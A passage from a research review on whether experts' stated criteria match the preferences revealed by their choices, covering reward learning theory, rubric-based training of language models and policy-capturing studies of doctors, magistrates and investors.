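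*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources of evidence that are ambiguous in different ways leaves less ambiguity than either source alone. It adds that most sources seem to be ambiguous in similar ways as long as the learner stays in one environment. Language has an advantage here because a speaker can talk about things that aren't present. Sumers and colleagues mention poisonous mushrooms, which a guide can warn a forager about before the forager has come across one.

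Jarne Ornia, Dyer and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decision Making observing an Expert*, work out what expert evidence is worth to a learner that makes repeated decisions. Their expert doesn't speak. The learner sees the results of the expert's decisions, though not the decisions themselves. Its expected loss over *T* rounds, compared with always acting as well as possible, is at most

C × √(*T* × (H − I))

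where C is a constant that depends on the problem, H is the learner's initial uncertainty about which action is best, and I is how much of that uncertainty it expects the expert's data to remove. If the data removes three quarters of the uncertainty, the limit on the loss is cut in half. This result assumes an expert who knows the truth and acts on it. The learner also calculates I from its own model of the expert, so a learner with the wrong model would overestimate what it stands to gain. The paper goes on to propose ways for a learner to work out when an expert deserves trust.

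In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) measured how much verbal instructions help a robot arm learn from demonstrations. The arm carries a mug of coffee past a table, a laptop and a person. A user who guides it in a curve around the laptop may want it to avoid the laptop, stay near the person or simply move in curves. Adding the instruction "Stay away from the laptop" makes clear which one the user means. A language model read each instruction and listed which of the 19 numbers describing the scene were relevant, and the researchers trained the robot's reward function to ignore the others. An earlier method, which used the instruction as an extra input alongside the scene, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

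In the simulated part of this study, the descriptions matched the preferences by design, because the researchers wrote the instructions from the same preferences they used to score the results. In the other part, two experts guided a real robot arm according to preferences they had been given, so they weren't explaining their own. The savings therefore show how much descriptions can help when they match the preferences behind them.

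The same experiments show that treating words as final can hurt learning. One version of the method deleted every number that the language model had marked irrelevant. It did well with perfect lists but badly with the language model's own lists, especially with more demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues think it had probably deleted numbers that mattered. The version that only penalised the reward function for relying on those numbers was robust to the mistakes. Later evidence cannot restore a deleted number, just as it cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero.

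#### What the speaker has to be like

Sumers and colleagues compare two kinds of message that a guide can give a tourist picking mushrooms. Descriptions give information such as what spots on a mushroom are worth, and instructions tell the tourist to pick a particular mushroom. If the tourist will visit only the patch in front of the guide, no message works better than an instruction. But if that mushroom is missing from the next patch, a tourist who takes the instruction literally can only guess, while one who knows what spots are worth can still use that knowledge. When 99 people played the guide, 96 used both kinds of message. They favoured instructions when the tourist would visit only the visible patch, and descriptions when the tourist would go on to others.

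The researchers then measured how much different listeners would earn in new patches after hearing one of the 2,772 messages. A listener that took messages literally earned 0.79 on average. One that inferred from the guide's choice of message how many patches the guide had in mind earned 0.94. Two listeners that each assumed a fixed number of patches earned 0.83 and 0.91. A listener given the true number earned 0.93, slightly less than the one that inferred it. Sumers and colleagues take this as a sign that people didn't follow the theory exactly.

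These gains depend on the model's assumptions about the speaker. It assumes that the speaker knows the true values, shares a vocabulary with the listener, and chooses, with some random error, the message that will earn the listener the most. In the experiment, the guides picked their messages from drop-down menus, and the game supplied the values, so nobody could misjudge their own taste. The results show that a listener can recover criteria that people are given, but the experiment didn't test criteria that people have to guess at in themselves.

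A speaker who cares only about the listener's earnings should sometimes exaggerate, such as by saying that spots are worth +2 when they are worth +1. People regularly chose the true message instead, even though the false one would have earned the listener more. So a helpful speaker and a truthful one can say different things, and a learner has to know which kind of speaker it is learning from.

Nguyen and colleagues need a different condition for their guarantees. Their agent treats the teacher's description of what it did as a request that its action would have fulfilled. If it hears that it turned left and walked to the bedroom, it has learned something about what to do when someone asks for that. The proof requires a "consistent" teacher. This means that the probability of the teacher describing an action in certain words equals the probability that someone who got that action as the ideal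 response had asked for it in those words. The descriptions must also differ enough between actions to tell them apart, the agent must be capable of representing the right behaviour, and each task must take a single decision. Given as much data as it needs in each of *t* rounds of training, the distance between the agent's average mix of actions and the ideal mix is then at most

(1/σ) × √(2 ln|A| / *t*)

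where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well the descriptions distinguish between them. With ten actions and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.43 after 100 rounds and 0.043 after 10,000. If the descriptions are vaguer and σ is only 0.05, reaching the same limits takes a hundred times as many rounds.

A curator can be consistent in this sense without being accurate. If she calls feasible proposals "novel" both when she describes them and when she asks for them, the learner will still bring her proposals she likes. If she calls them "novel" when she describes them but "feasible" when she asks for them, she is inconsistent and the guarantee no longer applies.

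Descriptions don't always save effort either. In experiments with simulated teachers, Nguyen and colleagues' agent, which learned from descriptions, needed roughly five to eight times as many training episodes as agents that learned from demonstrations. But its teacher didn't have to know how to do the task in the agent's terms, such as how to write the search patterns used in one experiment.

### Why choices alone are not enough

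Choices alone don't show what a person wants, which is a problem for a developer who distrusts descriptions and learns only from choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward *R*, which is what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner sees only the resulting behaviour, π = *p*(*R*). They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

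A curator who always takes the feasible proposal may want feasibility and choose well, or want novelty and choose badly every time. In the example, the learner avoids the second reading only because it assumes that she follows her true criterion with probability 0.8. If it assumed 0.2 instead, each feasible choice would count 4 to 1 in favour of novelty. Pairs in which one proposal is both more feasible and more novel could expose this mistake, because a curator who chose against her own wishes would usually take the worse proposal there. But every choice she could make would also fit a curator who wants infeasible proposals and usually picks the opposite of what she wants.

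Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out an explanation that reverses both the reward and the planner. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and the reversal adds very little to the program. An account in which the person wants nothing and merely has certain habits is among the simplest. The account that people would find reasonable is probably longer, since it has to spell out the person's particular biases. The argument for this last claim is informal. The proofs cover only programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly, because program length depends on the language.

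No one choosing research proposals seriously suspects a curator of wanting projects to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, which they call "normative assumptions". Common sense rules out absurd readings like this one, but it helps less with ordinary weaknesses. Krasheninnikov and colleagues imagine Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may have mentioned toast to impress her friends, or she may really want to eat healthily but keep giving in. Her meals are the same either way. Similarly, a curator might sincerely want novel research but lose her nerve whenever a committee is watching.

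Her description might show what she wants, but only if the learner assumes something about how her words relate to her wishes. Speaking is behaviour too, so a learner can explain any remark by some combination of what she wants and how she talks. The matching assumption is therefore a normative assumption. In the example, the learner observed neither the 0.95 nor the 0.8. A learner might try to estimate how reliable her descriptions are, but it would have to start from some other assumption.

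Every such assumption is partly wrong, so in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) ask how wrong it can be before the learner infers the wrong reward. They work out exact conditions for the three models of behaviour researchers use most, which assume that people act optimally or nearly so. They also cite experiments by others in which wrong models of behaviour led to large errors, and better models to smaller ones.

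But a small mistake can have a large effect. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers a learner that assumes people value a situation for itself, when they prefer it partly for what it leads to. A curator might favour proposals from well-known laboratories because those laboratories tend to finish their projects. A learner that mistook this for a preference for fame itself would keep selecting famous laboratories even where they no longer tended to finish their projects. In the paper's stylised example, even a slight confusion of this kind can make the learner's behaviour badly misaligned with what people want.

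A learner can also be wrong about which options the curator had. If she chose only from the objects in one storeroom, but the learner assumes she chose from the museum's whole catalogue, it will infer thousands of rejections that never happened. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies errors like this in robots that learn from demonstrations. Such an error can even help, if it makes the robot more confident in the true reward than a correct model would. Counting a repeated rationale as new evidence can help in the same way if the rationale is true. The learner then reaches the right answer sooner than the evidence justifies, and nobody has a reason to look for the mistake.

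## What happened when models were given experts' stated criteria?

If an expert's description expresses what guides her choices, a model should imitate her better with the description than without it. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine experts in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*. For seven of them, adding the stated criteria made the model less accurate. Other researchers have trained models on experts' written criteria with good results, but they mostly measured success by how well the models met written criteria. A model can get better at that without getting better at predicting what an expert would choose.

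### Nine experts and a questionnaire

Three of the nine experts worked in language-processing research and six in the IT industry. They had already scored business proposals that AI systems had generated from patents, on six qualities: technical validity, innovativeness, specificity, need validity, market size and competitive advantage. Lin and colleagues then used a questionnaire to ask the experts about their background, such as job and years of experience, and how they decided on a score for each quality. They also asked the experts to score a few example proposals and briefly explain the scores.

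The researchers adapted Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta, to each expert. The model learned from a few of the expert's scores and predicted the others, on 438 test proposals in total. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly. The researchers added the questionnaire answers through model editing, a technique that alters a small part of a model and was developed mostly for changing single facts. They used a version called AlphaEdit, which limits side effects on unrelated knowledge.

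The table gives the percentage of scores the model predicted correctly. The last two columns show the change, in percentage points, from editing with background information alone.

| Expert | Unadapted model | Edited with background only | Criteria added | Criteria and example reasoning added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33.8 | 33.8 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| B | 23.2 | 31.9 | −2.9 | −5.8 |
| C | 2.3 | 23.3 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
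| D | 9.4 | 20.3 | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| E | 17.5 | 22.8 | −3.5 | −3.5 |
| F | 15.3 | 28.2 | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| G | 15.0 | 31.7 | −13.3 | −10.0 |
| H | 14.4 | 34.4 | −3.3 | −7.8 |
| I | 14.3 | 38.6 | −4.3 | −12.9 |

Adding the experts' stated criteria to their background made the edited model more accurate for one expert, made no difference for another and made it less accurate for seven. With the example reasoning added too, accuracy was again lower than with background alone for seven of the nine. Averaged over the experts, the edited model got 29.4% of the scores right with background only, 26.3% with criteria added and 24.3% with both criteria and reasoning added. All three results are better than the unadapted model's 16.1%.

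The experiment is better evidence that the criteria failed to help than that they did harm. Most of the losses are small. Expert C's loss is equivalent to one changed prediction out of 43, and even expert G's is only eight out of 60. If the criteria made no real difference and each result was equally likely to go up or down, at least seven of the eight would still move in the same direction about 7% of the time. The choice of examples also mattered at least as much as the criteria did. When Lin and colleagues edited the model with a single example, the average gain ranged from 2.5 to 8.0 points depending on which of ten examples they used.

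The experts' own scores also changed when the researchers asked them to score some proposals again about three months after the first round. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 25% fell by one point and 37.5% rose by one point. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores this covers, and the percentages are consistent with as few as eight, so the true rate of change could be quite different. The main experiment gave models no credit for predictions that were off by one point, which is too strict if the experts' own scores vary by that much.

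### Inaccurate criteria or an unsuitable method?

Lin and colleagues suggest that the experts relied partly on knowledge they could not put into words. They also point out that the experts answered the questionnaire after scoring, so they may have been rationalising their scores. Either could be true, but it is also possible that the criteria were accurate and that editing is a poor way to get them into a model.

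The researchers tested the stated criteria only with model editing. They did not report results for putting the criteria in the prompt, where language models usually get their instructions, or for including them in further training. Editing techniques were built for facts such as which city a building is in, and an expert's account of how she judges innovativeness is much harder to reduce to a single association. For some experts, editing also did much worse than further training on their scores. Further training reached 45.9% for expert D, compared with 20.3% for editing with background, and 43.5% for expert B, compared with 31.9%. Editing did slightly better than further training for five of the other experts.

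The results for individual qualities also point to a problem with the model. Averaged over experts and numbers of edits, accuracy was above 33% for technical validity, market size and specificity, but only 9.9% for competitive advantage, 6.1% for need validity and 4.1% for innovativeness. On a scale of ten points or fewer, someone who always gave the expert's most common score would be right at least 10% of the time. Tacit knowledge can explain why a model does no better than that, but not why it does worse. Lin and colleagues think the difficult qualities depend more on outside knowledge and values. But market size surely does too, and the model did fairly well on that.

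A better experiment would vary the text and the method separately. It could start with an invented expert whose scores follow a written rule exactly. If giving the model that rule doesn't help it predict the scores, the method can't make use of accurate text, and its failures are not evidence about real experts. The researchers could then test how well the model predicts each real expert's scores when given her stated criteria, no text, another expert's criteria, or criteria inferred from her past scores. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) describes one way to infer criteria. Its method turns a person's history into a list of yes-or-no criteria and scores a new response by the share it meets.

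| Result | Likely explanation |
| --- | --- |
| The invented expert's rule doesn't help | The method can't use accurate text |
| The rule and the inferred criteria help, but the stated criteria don't | The stated criteria misdescribe or omit what guides her scores |
| Her own criteria help no more than a colleague's | Her description contains little that is specific to her |
| Criteria she wrote before scoring help, but later ones don't | She explained her scores after the fact, or her criteria changed |

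The test would have to try each text in the prompt and in further training as well as in editing. The texts should also be about the same length, because extra words alone can be a problem. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites work in which agreement fell after language models elaborated on rubrics written by people. The test would also have to use scores that were not used to infer the criteria, or the inferred criteria would have an unfair advantage.

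### Training in which words helped

Developers often train chatbots on pairs of responses, one of which a person has marked as better. *Data-Centric Human Preference with Rationales for Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) adds a rationale to each pair, meaning a text that explains why the preferred response is better. The probability of seeing both the preference and the rationale then splits into two factors:

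P(preference, rationale | prompt) = P(preference | prompt) × P(rationale | prompt, preference)

The model trains on both factors, and a developer chooses how much weight to give the rationale. This assumes less than the novelty example, in which the learner treated a curator's words and choices as independent signs of the same intent. The formula here holds for any two events, whether or not the reason led to the preference. A model trained this way learns which reasons go with which preferences. That could teach it something useful about good responses even if people made up their reasons afterwards, so an improvement would not show that people gave their real reasons.

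Rubrics have a more direct effect in reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, receives a numerical reward for each one, and shifts towards responses that earn more. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe rubrics as a way to give a model feedback "aligned with expert intent", which is the matching assumption in a few words. In the simplest version, another language model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is

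(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all the criteria)

In another version, the checking model reads all the criteria and gives one overall rating.

Gunjal and colleagues compared sources of rubrics using HealthBench, which contains 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians (*ClinConsensus*, 2026). They trained a model on about 3,500 conversations and tested it on another 1,000. The model scored 23.9% when the reward was an overall rating made without a rubric. Basing the ratings on the physicians' rubrics raised the score to 34.8%.

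However, rubrics written by a language model that had seen a good answer to each question did about as well, at 35.9%. Rubrics it wrote without seeing those answers led to a score of 32.0%. The benefit may have come mostly from the medical content, which a good answer also contains, rather than from anything that only the physicians could have told the developers about their own judgment. The test also used physicians' rubrics to mark the responses, so it shows that a model can learn to meet the kind of criteria physicians write, but not which answers those physicians would pick.

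Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, trained a model on science and mathematics problems using expert-written rubrics that averaged 18 criteria each. The model's score on similar rubrics rose from 33.6% to 39.2%, compared with 36.7% after training on a language model's overall ratings. They also included some tests that don't depend on rubrics. On one of these, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions called GPQA-Diamond, training with the experts' rubrics raised the score less, from 34.7% to 36.2%, and training on the overall ratings did not raise it.

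They also trained a model on everyday questions with rubrics written by people. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares responses, rose from 30.0% to 46.4%, but when corrected for response length, it went from 28.2% to 28.0%. The rubrics may have taught the model mainly to write more, perhaps because a longer response has more chances to meet a criterion.

Rezaei and colleagues also work out how much harm an incomplete rubric can do. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of yes-or-no criteria and that the rubric has the right weights for the ones it includes. The difference between the training step the model takes and the one it should take is then at most

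S × (total weight of the missing criteria)

where S measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes in its settings. A rubric that leaves out one minor criterion can therefore cause only a small error per step. By the same argument, a wrong weight on a criterion in the rubric adds an error of its own, which the formula doesn't cover.

In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about detecting carbon dioxide awards nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. A response gets full marks even if it adds an irrelevant fact about solubility. To fix this, they have a language model compare pairs of responses during training and turn the differences it finds into new criteria. This raised the score on the experts' rubrics further, to about 41.5%. Because the new criteria came from a language model, they may well improve responses without reflecting anything the experts had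 in mind.

#### Criteria written to fit a choice

In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' choices before writing the criteria. For each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions, three physicians independently chose the better answer. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs, and their kappa was 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric for each pair based on the question, the two answers and the majority's preference. One physician suggested changes and another checked them, repeating this until both accepted the rubric. One round was enough for 75.3% of the pairs.

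Training a small model on these examples raised its score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult part of HealthBench, from 5.2% to 22.9%. But a language model wrote the first draft of every rubric after being told which answer had won, and it had to find reasons for that result. The rubrics are therefore very weak evidence of why the physicians voted as they did, even though they worked well for training, at least on a test that also uses physicians' rubrics. So neither better performance after training on descriptions nor the poor results from editing can establish whether the descriptions match the choices.

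A pilot study by Lyu and colleagues also bears on the doubt about editing. They showed GPT-5.1 the physicians' rubrics for 3,000 HealthBench questions, had it write responses, and trained a model to imitate those responses. The trained model's score on those questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but it showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other questions. Gunjal and colleagues did get better results on new HealthBench questions when they used the physicians' rubrics as rewards. They trained a different model, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but their results suggest that the same kind of criteria can fail with one training method and help with another.

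*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, describes benefits of using them even where answers can be checked. In one study it covers, a model learned more from answer checks for closed problems combined with rubrics for open ones than from either alone.

### When the rubric defines success

A hospital might use a rubric to set a standard, such as requiring every answer to a worried parent to explain when to call an ambulance. A doctor who prefers an answer without that advice has departed from the standard, but her preference is not evidence that the rubric is inaccurate. The hospital might also use a rubric to predict which answers its best doctor would choose. That rubric is wrong if it keeps scoring the answers she rejects above the ones she chooses, even if she wrote it.

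Most of the training studies treat the rubric as the standard, and *T-FIX*, a benchmark by Havaldar, You and colleagues (2025), does so openly. It measures whether a language model explains its predictions with considerations that experts find relevant. For sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, one criterion is that being over 65 increases the risk. A language model drafted the criteria from published research, and experts in medicine, astronomy and psychology revised them, leaving about 90% unchanged. The score depends on how well the claims in an explanation fit the approved criteria. It would be the same even if a clinician who approved the criterion about age hardly considered age when treating patients. The scores therefore can't show whether experts describe their own decisions accurately, which *T-FIX* wasn't designed to test.

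High agreement between a rubric-based program and experts may also mean only that they apply the criteria similarly. *RubricsTree* (2026) broke broad principles for judging health assistants into a tree of yes-or-no criteria. Agreement with six experts on overall scores rose from 0.29 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect. Agreement on individual criteria, measured by kappa, rose from 0.43 to 0.79. Clear criteria evidently help a program judge as experts do whether an answer meets them, but an expert can agree that an answer meets every criterion and still prefer a different one.

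### Do rubric scores match experts' preferences?

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to answering this question. In the study, 51 lawyers judged responses to 30 legal tasks, such as revising a clause in a client's favour. A language model wrote responses to each task at three levels of quality, following instructions about matters such as depth of analysis and precision. On some tasks, a lawyer scored one response from each level using a rubric written by other legal experts. On other tasks, the lawyer chose the better response in each pair. Altogether, the lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

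The lawyers preferred the higher-quality response in 66.9% of comparisons. Their rubric scores ranked it higher in 54.2%, counting ties as half, when chance would give 50%. The researchers also pooled the judgments on each task and compared the resulting order with the intended one. The average correlation was 0.91 for preferences and 0.15 for rubric scores. This gap looks larger partly because pooling removes much of the error in individual judgments, and because with only three levels to rank, swapping two adjacent levels cuts the correlation from 1 to 0.5. The rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per score against 1.9 minutes per comparison.

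The rubrics did poorly partly because they often didn't distinguish between responses. When Yang and colleagues compared responses from different levels on a single criterion, about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. The lawyers may also have noticed strengths that the rubrics left out, such as persuasive force. Or they may have judged by length, since the better responses were usually longer.

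To test the effect of length, the researchers rewrote the weaker responses so that the other response in the pair became the longer one, and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the preferences' advantage over chance was associated with length. That would leave about 6 of the original 17 points, not far above the rubrics' 4, though nobody adjusted the rubric scores in the same way. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps a good response as much as being shorter hurts it. And a thorough legal analysis may need more words, in which case the lawyers were right to prefer longer responses.

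Even without the problem of length, the experiment measures how well each method recovers an order that the researchers built in. It doesn't measure whether a lawyer's rubric scores agree with her own preferences, because no lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers who judged the responses also didn't write the rubrics. The results show that a rubric written by competent experts can miss differences that other experts notice, but they don't show that anyone misdescribed their own criteria.

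Rubrics don't always do worse. In a study of US law exams that *SoK* reviews, a judge that compared answers in pairs using the rubric did no better than one that graded each answer against it. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts both rated paintings and compared them in pairs. They agreed with each other more when comparing, in at least 14 of 15 combinations of painting category and quality. This may only be because people use rating scales differently, since two experts who prefer the same painting can still disagree about whether it deserves a 7 or an 8.

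*ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used experts' preferences to test a rubric. Thirty-one people, nearly all doctoral students, compared pairs of answers to research questions in their own fields. When asked which answer was better, a language model agreed with the experts' choice 71% of the time. Adding a score for how fully each answer covered a rubric of about eight items raised agreement to 74%. The experts agreed with one another 84% of the time, so the rubric closed about a quarter of the gap between the model's agreement with experts and the experts' agreement with one another.

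This is a fair test, because the rubric could have failed it. But a language model, not the experts, compiled the rubric, largely from survey articles in which other researchers summarised their field. The rubric helped to predict the experts' choices because people in a field share many ideas about what makes work good. Shared ideas also allowed outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment to guess the effect of good grades. To find out whether an expert's own description adds anything, researchers would have to compare how well it and a rubric like this one predict that expert's choices.

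## Do the stated criteria carry the same weight in the choices?

Psychologists use a method called policy capturing, or judgment analysis, to compare the weights that experts claim to use with the weights their choices reveal. An expert judges a series of cases, and a researcher estimates the revealed weights by fitting a statistical model to the judgments. The comparison is useful because a curator can name all the right criteria and still be wrong about which one usually determines the choice.

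### How to run the test

Suppose a reviewer of research proposals says that novelty matters most to her. Before she sees any test items, a researcher asks her to divide 100 points among novelty, feasibility and the strength of the team. The timing matters because people state different weights before and after a task, as Harries (1995) notes in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, a thesis on British family doctors. If the reviewer gave her weights afterwards, she might also adjust them to fit the choices she remembered.

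The expert needs to know how widely each feature will vary. She could sensibly give feasibility 60 points if the test compares near-certain projects with hopeless ones, but 10 points might be enough if it compares a 70% chance of success with an 80% chance.

The researcher then builds pairs of proposals in which the features vary independently, so that the more novel proposal is no more or less likely to be the more feasible one. In a simple design, each feature is either strong or weak, and the two proposals differ on all three. This gives four kinds of pair. In one, the same proposal is better on every feature. In each of the other three, one proposal is better on two features and the other is better on the third. The researcher shuffles which proposal comes first and shows some pairs twice to measure how often the reviewer gives the same answer again, which is called retest agreement.

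Logistic regression, a standard model for choices between two options, then estimates how much each feature counted:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₁d₁ + b₂d₂ + b₃d₃)))

Here d₁ is +1 if A is the more novel proposal and −1 if B is, and d₂ and d₃ are defined the same way for feasibility and team. The fitted weights b₁, b₂ and b₃ are the values that make her choices most probable. This model is the earlier formula for choices, with the score *r* written as a weighted sum of features.

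In an invented example, she judges 200 pairs, 50 of each kind. When one proposal is better on all three features, she picks it 41 times out of 50. She picks the proposal that is better on novelty and feasibility 36 times, the one better on feasibility and team 35 times, and the one better on novelty and team only 21 times. The table shows the result. Each fitted share is that feature's b divided by the sum of all three b's.

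| Feature (invented data) | Stated share | Fitted b (95% interval) | Fitted share (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novelty | 50% | 0.32 (0.01 to 0.63) | 21% (4% to 38%) |
| Feasibility | 30% | 0.91 (0.59 to 1.22) | 60% (42% to 79%) |
| Team | 20% | 0.27 (−0.04 to 0.58) | 18% (1% to 36%) |

The intervals show how far chance could have moved the estimates. Her stated share for the team lies well inside its interval, but her stated shares for novelty and feasibility lie outside theirs. By her stated weights, novelty and team together should outweigh feasibility 70 to 30, yet she took the feasible proposal in 29 of those 50 pairs. She probably cares about novelty, but less than she says.

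With 50 pairs instead of 200, the intervals would be about twice as wide. The interval for novelty would reach 55%, so the researcher could no longer rule out her account.

### What can spoil the comparison

Rakow (2014) points out in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* that researchers in this kind of study try to recover two models, one from the expert's choices and one from her words. A mismatch between the models doesn't necessarily mean that she lacks insight, because the researchers may have failed to recover one or both of them.

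Correlated features are the most familiar problem. If the stronger team had always submitted the more novel proposal, the data would determine only the sum of those two weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0, 0 and 0.6, or 0.3 and 0.3 would all predict the same choices. Varying the features independently solves this, but it can produce items that would never occur. In a test for museum curators, varying date and medium independently would require a Renaissance photograph, and a curator's choice about one would be hard to interpret.

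Leaving out a feature can also distort the estimated weights. If the reviewer likes clear writing and the feasible proposals happen to be the clearer ones, the estimate will overstate how much she values feasibility. If clarity is unrelated to the other features, leaving it out mostly makes her choices look more random.

Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), writing in the *Brunswik Society Newsletter*, divide the variation in a person's judgments into a part that follows the features, or "cues", and a remainder that they treat as inconsistency. But the remainder can also come from a feature missing from the model or a rule the model can't express. Repeating items helps to separate these causes from inconsistency. A reviewer who changes her answer to a repeated pair is being inconsistent, whereas one who gives the same answer twice to a pair the model gets wrong is probably using a feature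 or rule that the model lacks.

People may also express weights on a different scale from the one the statistics use. According to the research that Harries reviews, people looking at unfamiliar data don't notice correlations of 0.2 or 0.4, and describe correlations of 0.6 and 0.8 as small. Someone who has trouble judging how strongly two things are related will have trouble expressing the influence of novelty in points, even if she has a fair sense of how she chooses.

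Her rule may not be a weighted sum. In *Analyzing the Expert Judge* (1968), Slovic had two stockbrokers rate the growth potential of stocks on 11 factors from published reports. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors, so the effect of one factor depended on the level of another. A reviewer might say "novelty comes first" because she rejects unoriginal proposals and then picks the most feasible of the rest. If every proposal in the test is original enough to pass, novelty will get a small fitted weight even though her description is true. The researcher can include some unoriginal proposals and add terms for combinations of features, but each extra term requires more choices to estimate.

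A weighted sum can still be a useful summary. Doherty and colleagues say that hundreds of studies have produced useful models of judgment this way, even where the models don't match the mental steps. A fitted weight describes how a curator's choices vary with a feature, and a curator who says that novelty matters most is usually making that kind of claim.

### What experts' weights look like

Investment was an early subject for this research because successful investors often couldn't explain their success. In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman (1972) proposed policy capturing as a way to reveal investors' reasoning, and tried it in an experiment. They warned that their sample of people and cases was too limited to do more than illustrate the method, so the experiment is a poor basis for claims about stockbrokers in general.

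Across the wider literature, people tend to understate how much the most important cues influence them and overstate the influence of minor ones. Their stated weights are therefore more even than the weights fitted to their choices. Harries found a similar pattern among general practitioners (GPs), who judged how likely they would be to prescribe a drug to each of several hypothetical patients. Each patient description contained 12 or 13 cues, such as smoking habits. On average, only four cues detectably influenced a doctor's decisions, but when the doctors rated the cues afterwards, they gave substantial importance to some of the others.

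The doctors also agreed with one another more in their stated weights than in their fitted ones, as one would expect if their descriptions came partly from shared training. Similarly, outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment could guess what readers would say about good grades. Harries considered and rejected the explanation that the mismatch was a side effect of using weighted sums.

How well people's stated weights describe their judgments varies a lot between studies. In a study by Luckett and Hirst, cited by Harries, the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was between 0.76 and 0.86, depending on the feedback people had received. In another, by Kirwan and colleagues, giving every cue the same weight described the judgments of 49 of 89 people better than their stated weights did. Most comparisons between stated and equal weights favour the stated weights.

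Such correlations can overstate people's insight into their own weights. Someone who knows only which cues she ignored will get a fairly high correlation if she ignored many, even if she knows nothing about the relative importance of the rest. And because people tend to state roughly equal weights, someone who uses all the cues about equally will seem to have excellent insight. A more informative test is whether the expert correctly ranks the cues with the largest fitted weights.

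### One reason or many?

English magistrates decide whether a defendant waits for the next hearing on unconditional bail, on conditional bail, or in custody. For *Bailing and jailing the fast and frugal way* (2001), Dhami gave 81 magistrates 27 invented cases. The cases varied independently on nine cues, including age, race, the seriousness of the offence, the strength of the prosecution's case and whether the police had already granted bail. She counted both conditional bail and custody as "punitive". Three cases per cue were too few to fit a logistic regression for each magistrate, so she compared three simpler models.

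Two of them combine all nine cues. Franklin's rule weights each cue's value by how often the magistrate was punitive when the cue had that value, adds up the weights that apply to a case, and predicts a punitive decision if the total reaches a threshold. Dawes' rule counts the cues that point towards punishment. The third model, which Dhami calls the Matching Heuristic, checks one cue at a time, starting with the one that best predicts punishment. It predicts a punitive decision as soon as a cue has the critical value, and a lenient decision if none does within a set number of cues.

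The Matching Heuristic described the magistrates' decisions better than the other two rules did, including on cases that Dhami had not used to build the models. For 75% of the magistrates, its best version used a single cue. For example, the rule "be punitive if the offence is serious" fitted one magistrate's decisions better than any version with more cues. Some magistrates relied on cues that the law on bail doesn't mention, but they didn't report these "extra-legal" cues as influential.

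The result is strong evidence against the idea that magistrates weigh nine considerations about equally, but weaker evidence against weighing in general. Franklin's rule can't give one cue most of the weight, so it is bound to do badly with someone who relies on one cue. For the magistrate who seemed to go by the offence alone, it gave the offence a weight of 0.78 and every other cue at least 0.67. Dhami cites research in which such rules came close to regression. But here a regression could have given the other eight cues weights near zero, and it would then have made the same predictions as the one-cue rule.

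The magistrates were not entirely consistent either. Seven cases appeared twice, and the average kappa between the two decisions was 0.69. Twenty-nine magistrates were perfectly consistent, while 12 scored below 0.40. No description can be expected to account for the choices of those 12.

Dhami also studied real hearings in *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003). A simple rule again predicted bail decisions in two courts better than a more complex model did. The courts mostly followed earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution or the previous bench. These earlier decisions weren't significantly related to the facts of the case, so the courts weren't indirectly weighing those facts by following them.

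Other judges may work differently. Leiser and Schatzberg (2008), in *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, modelled sentences in 639 files from traffic courts. They fitted the number of cues separately for each model and tested the models on cases not used for fitting. They did not reproduce Dhami's finding that the Matching Heuristic was superior. Sentencing a driver is a different task from granting bail, so both results may be right. But to show that an expert uses one reason, a researcher should compare a one-reason rule with a weighted sum that can put most of its weight on one feature.

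### Recognising one's own weights

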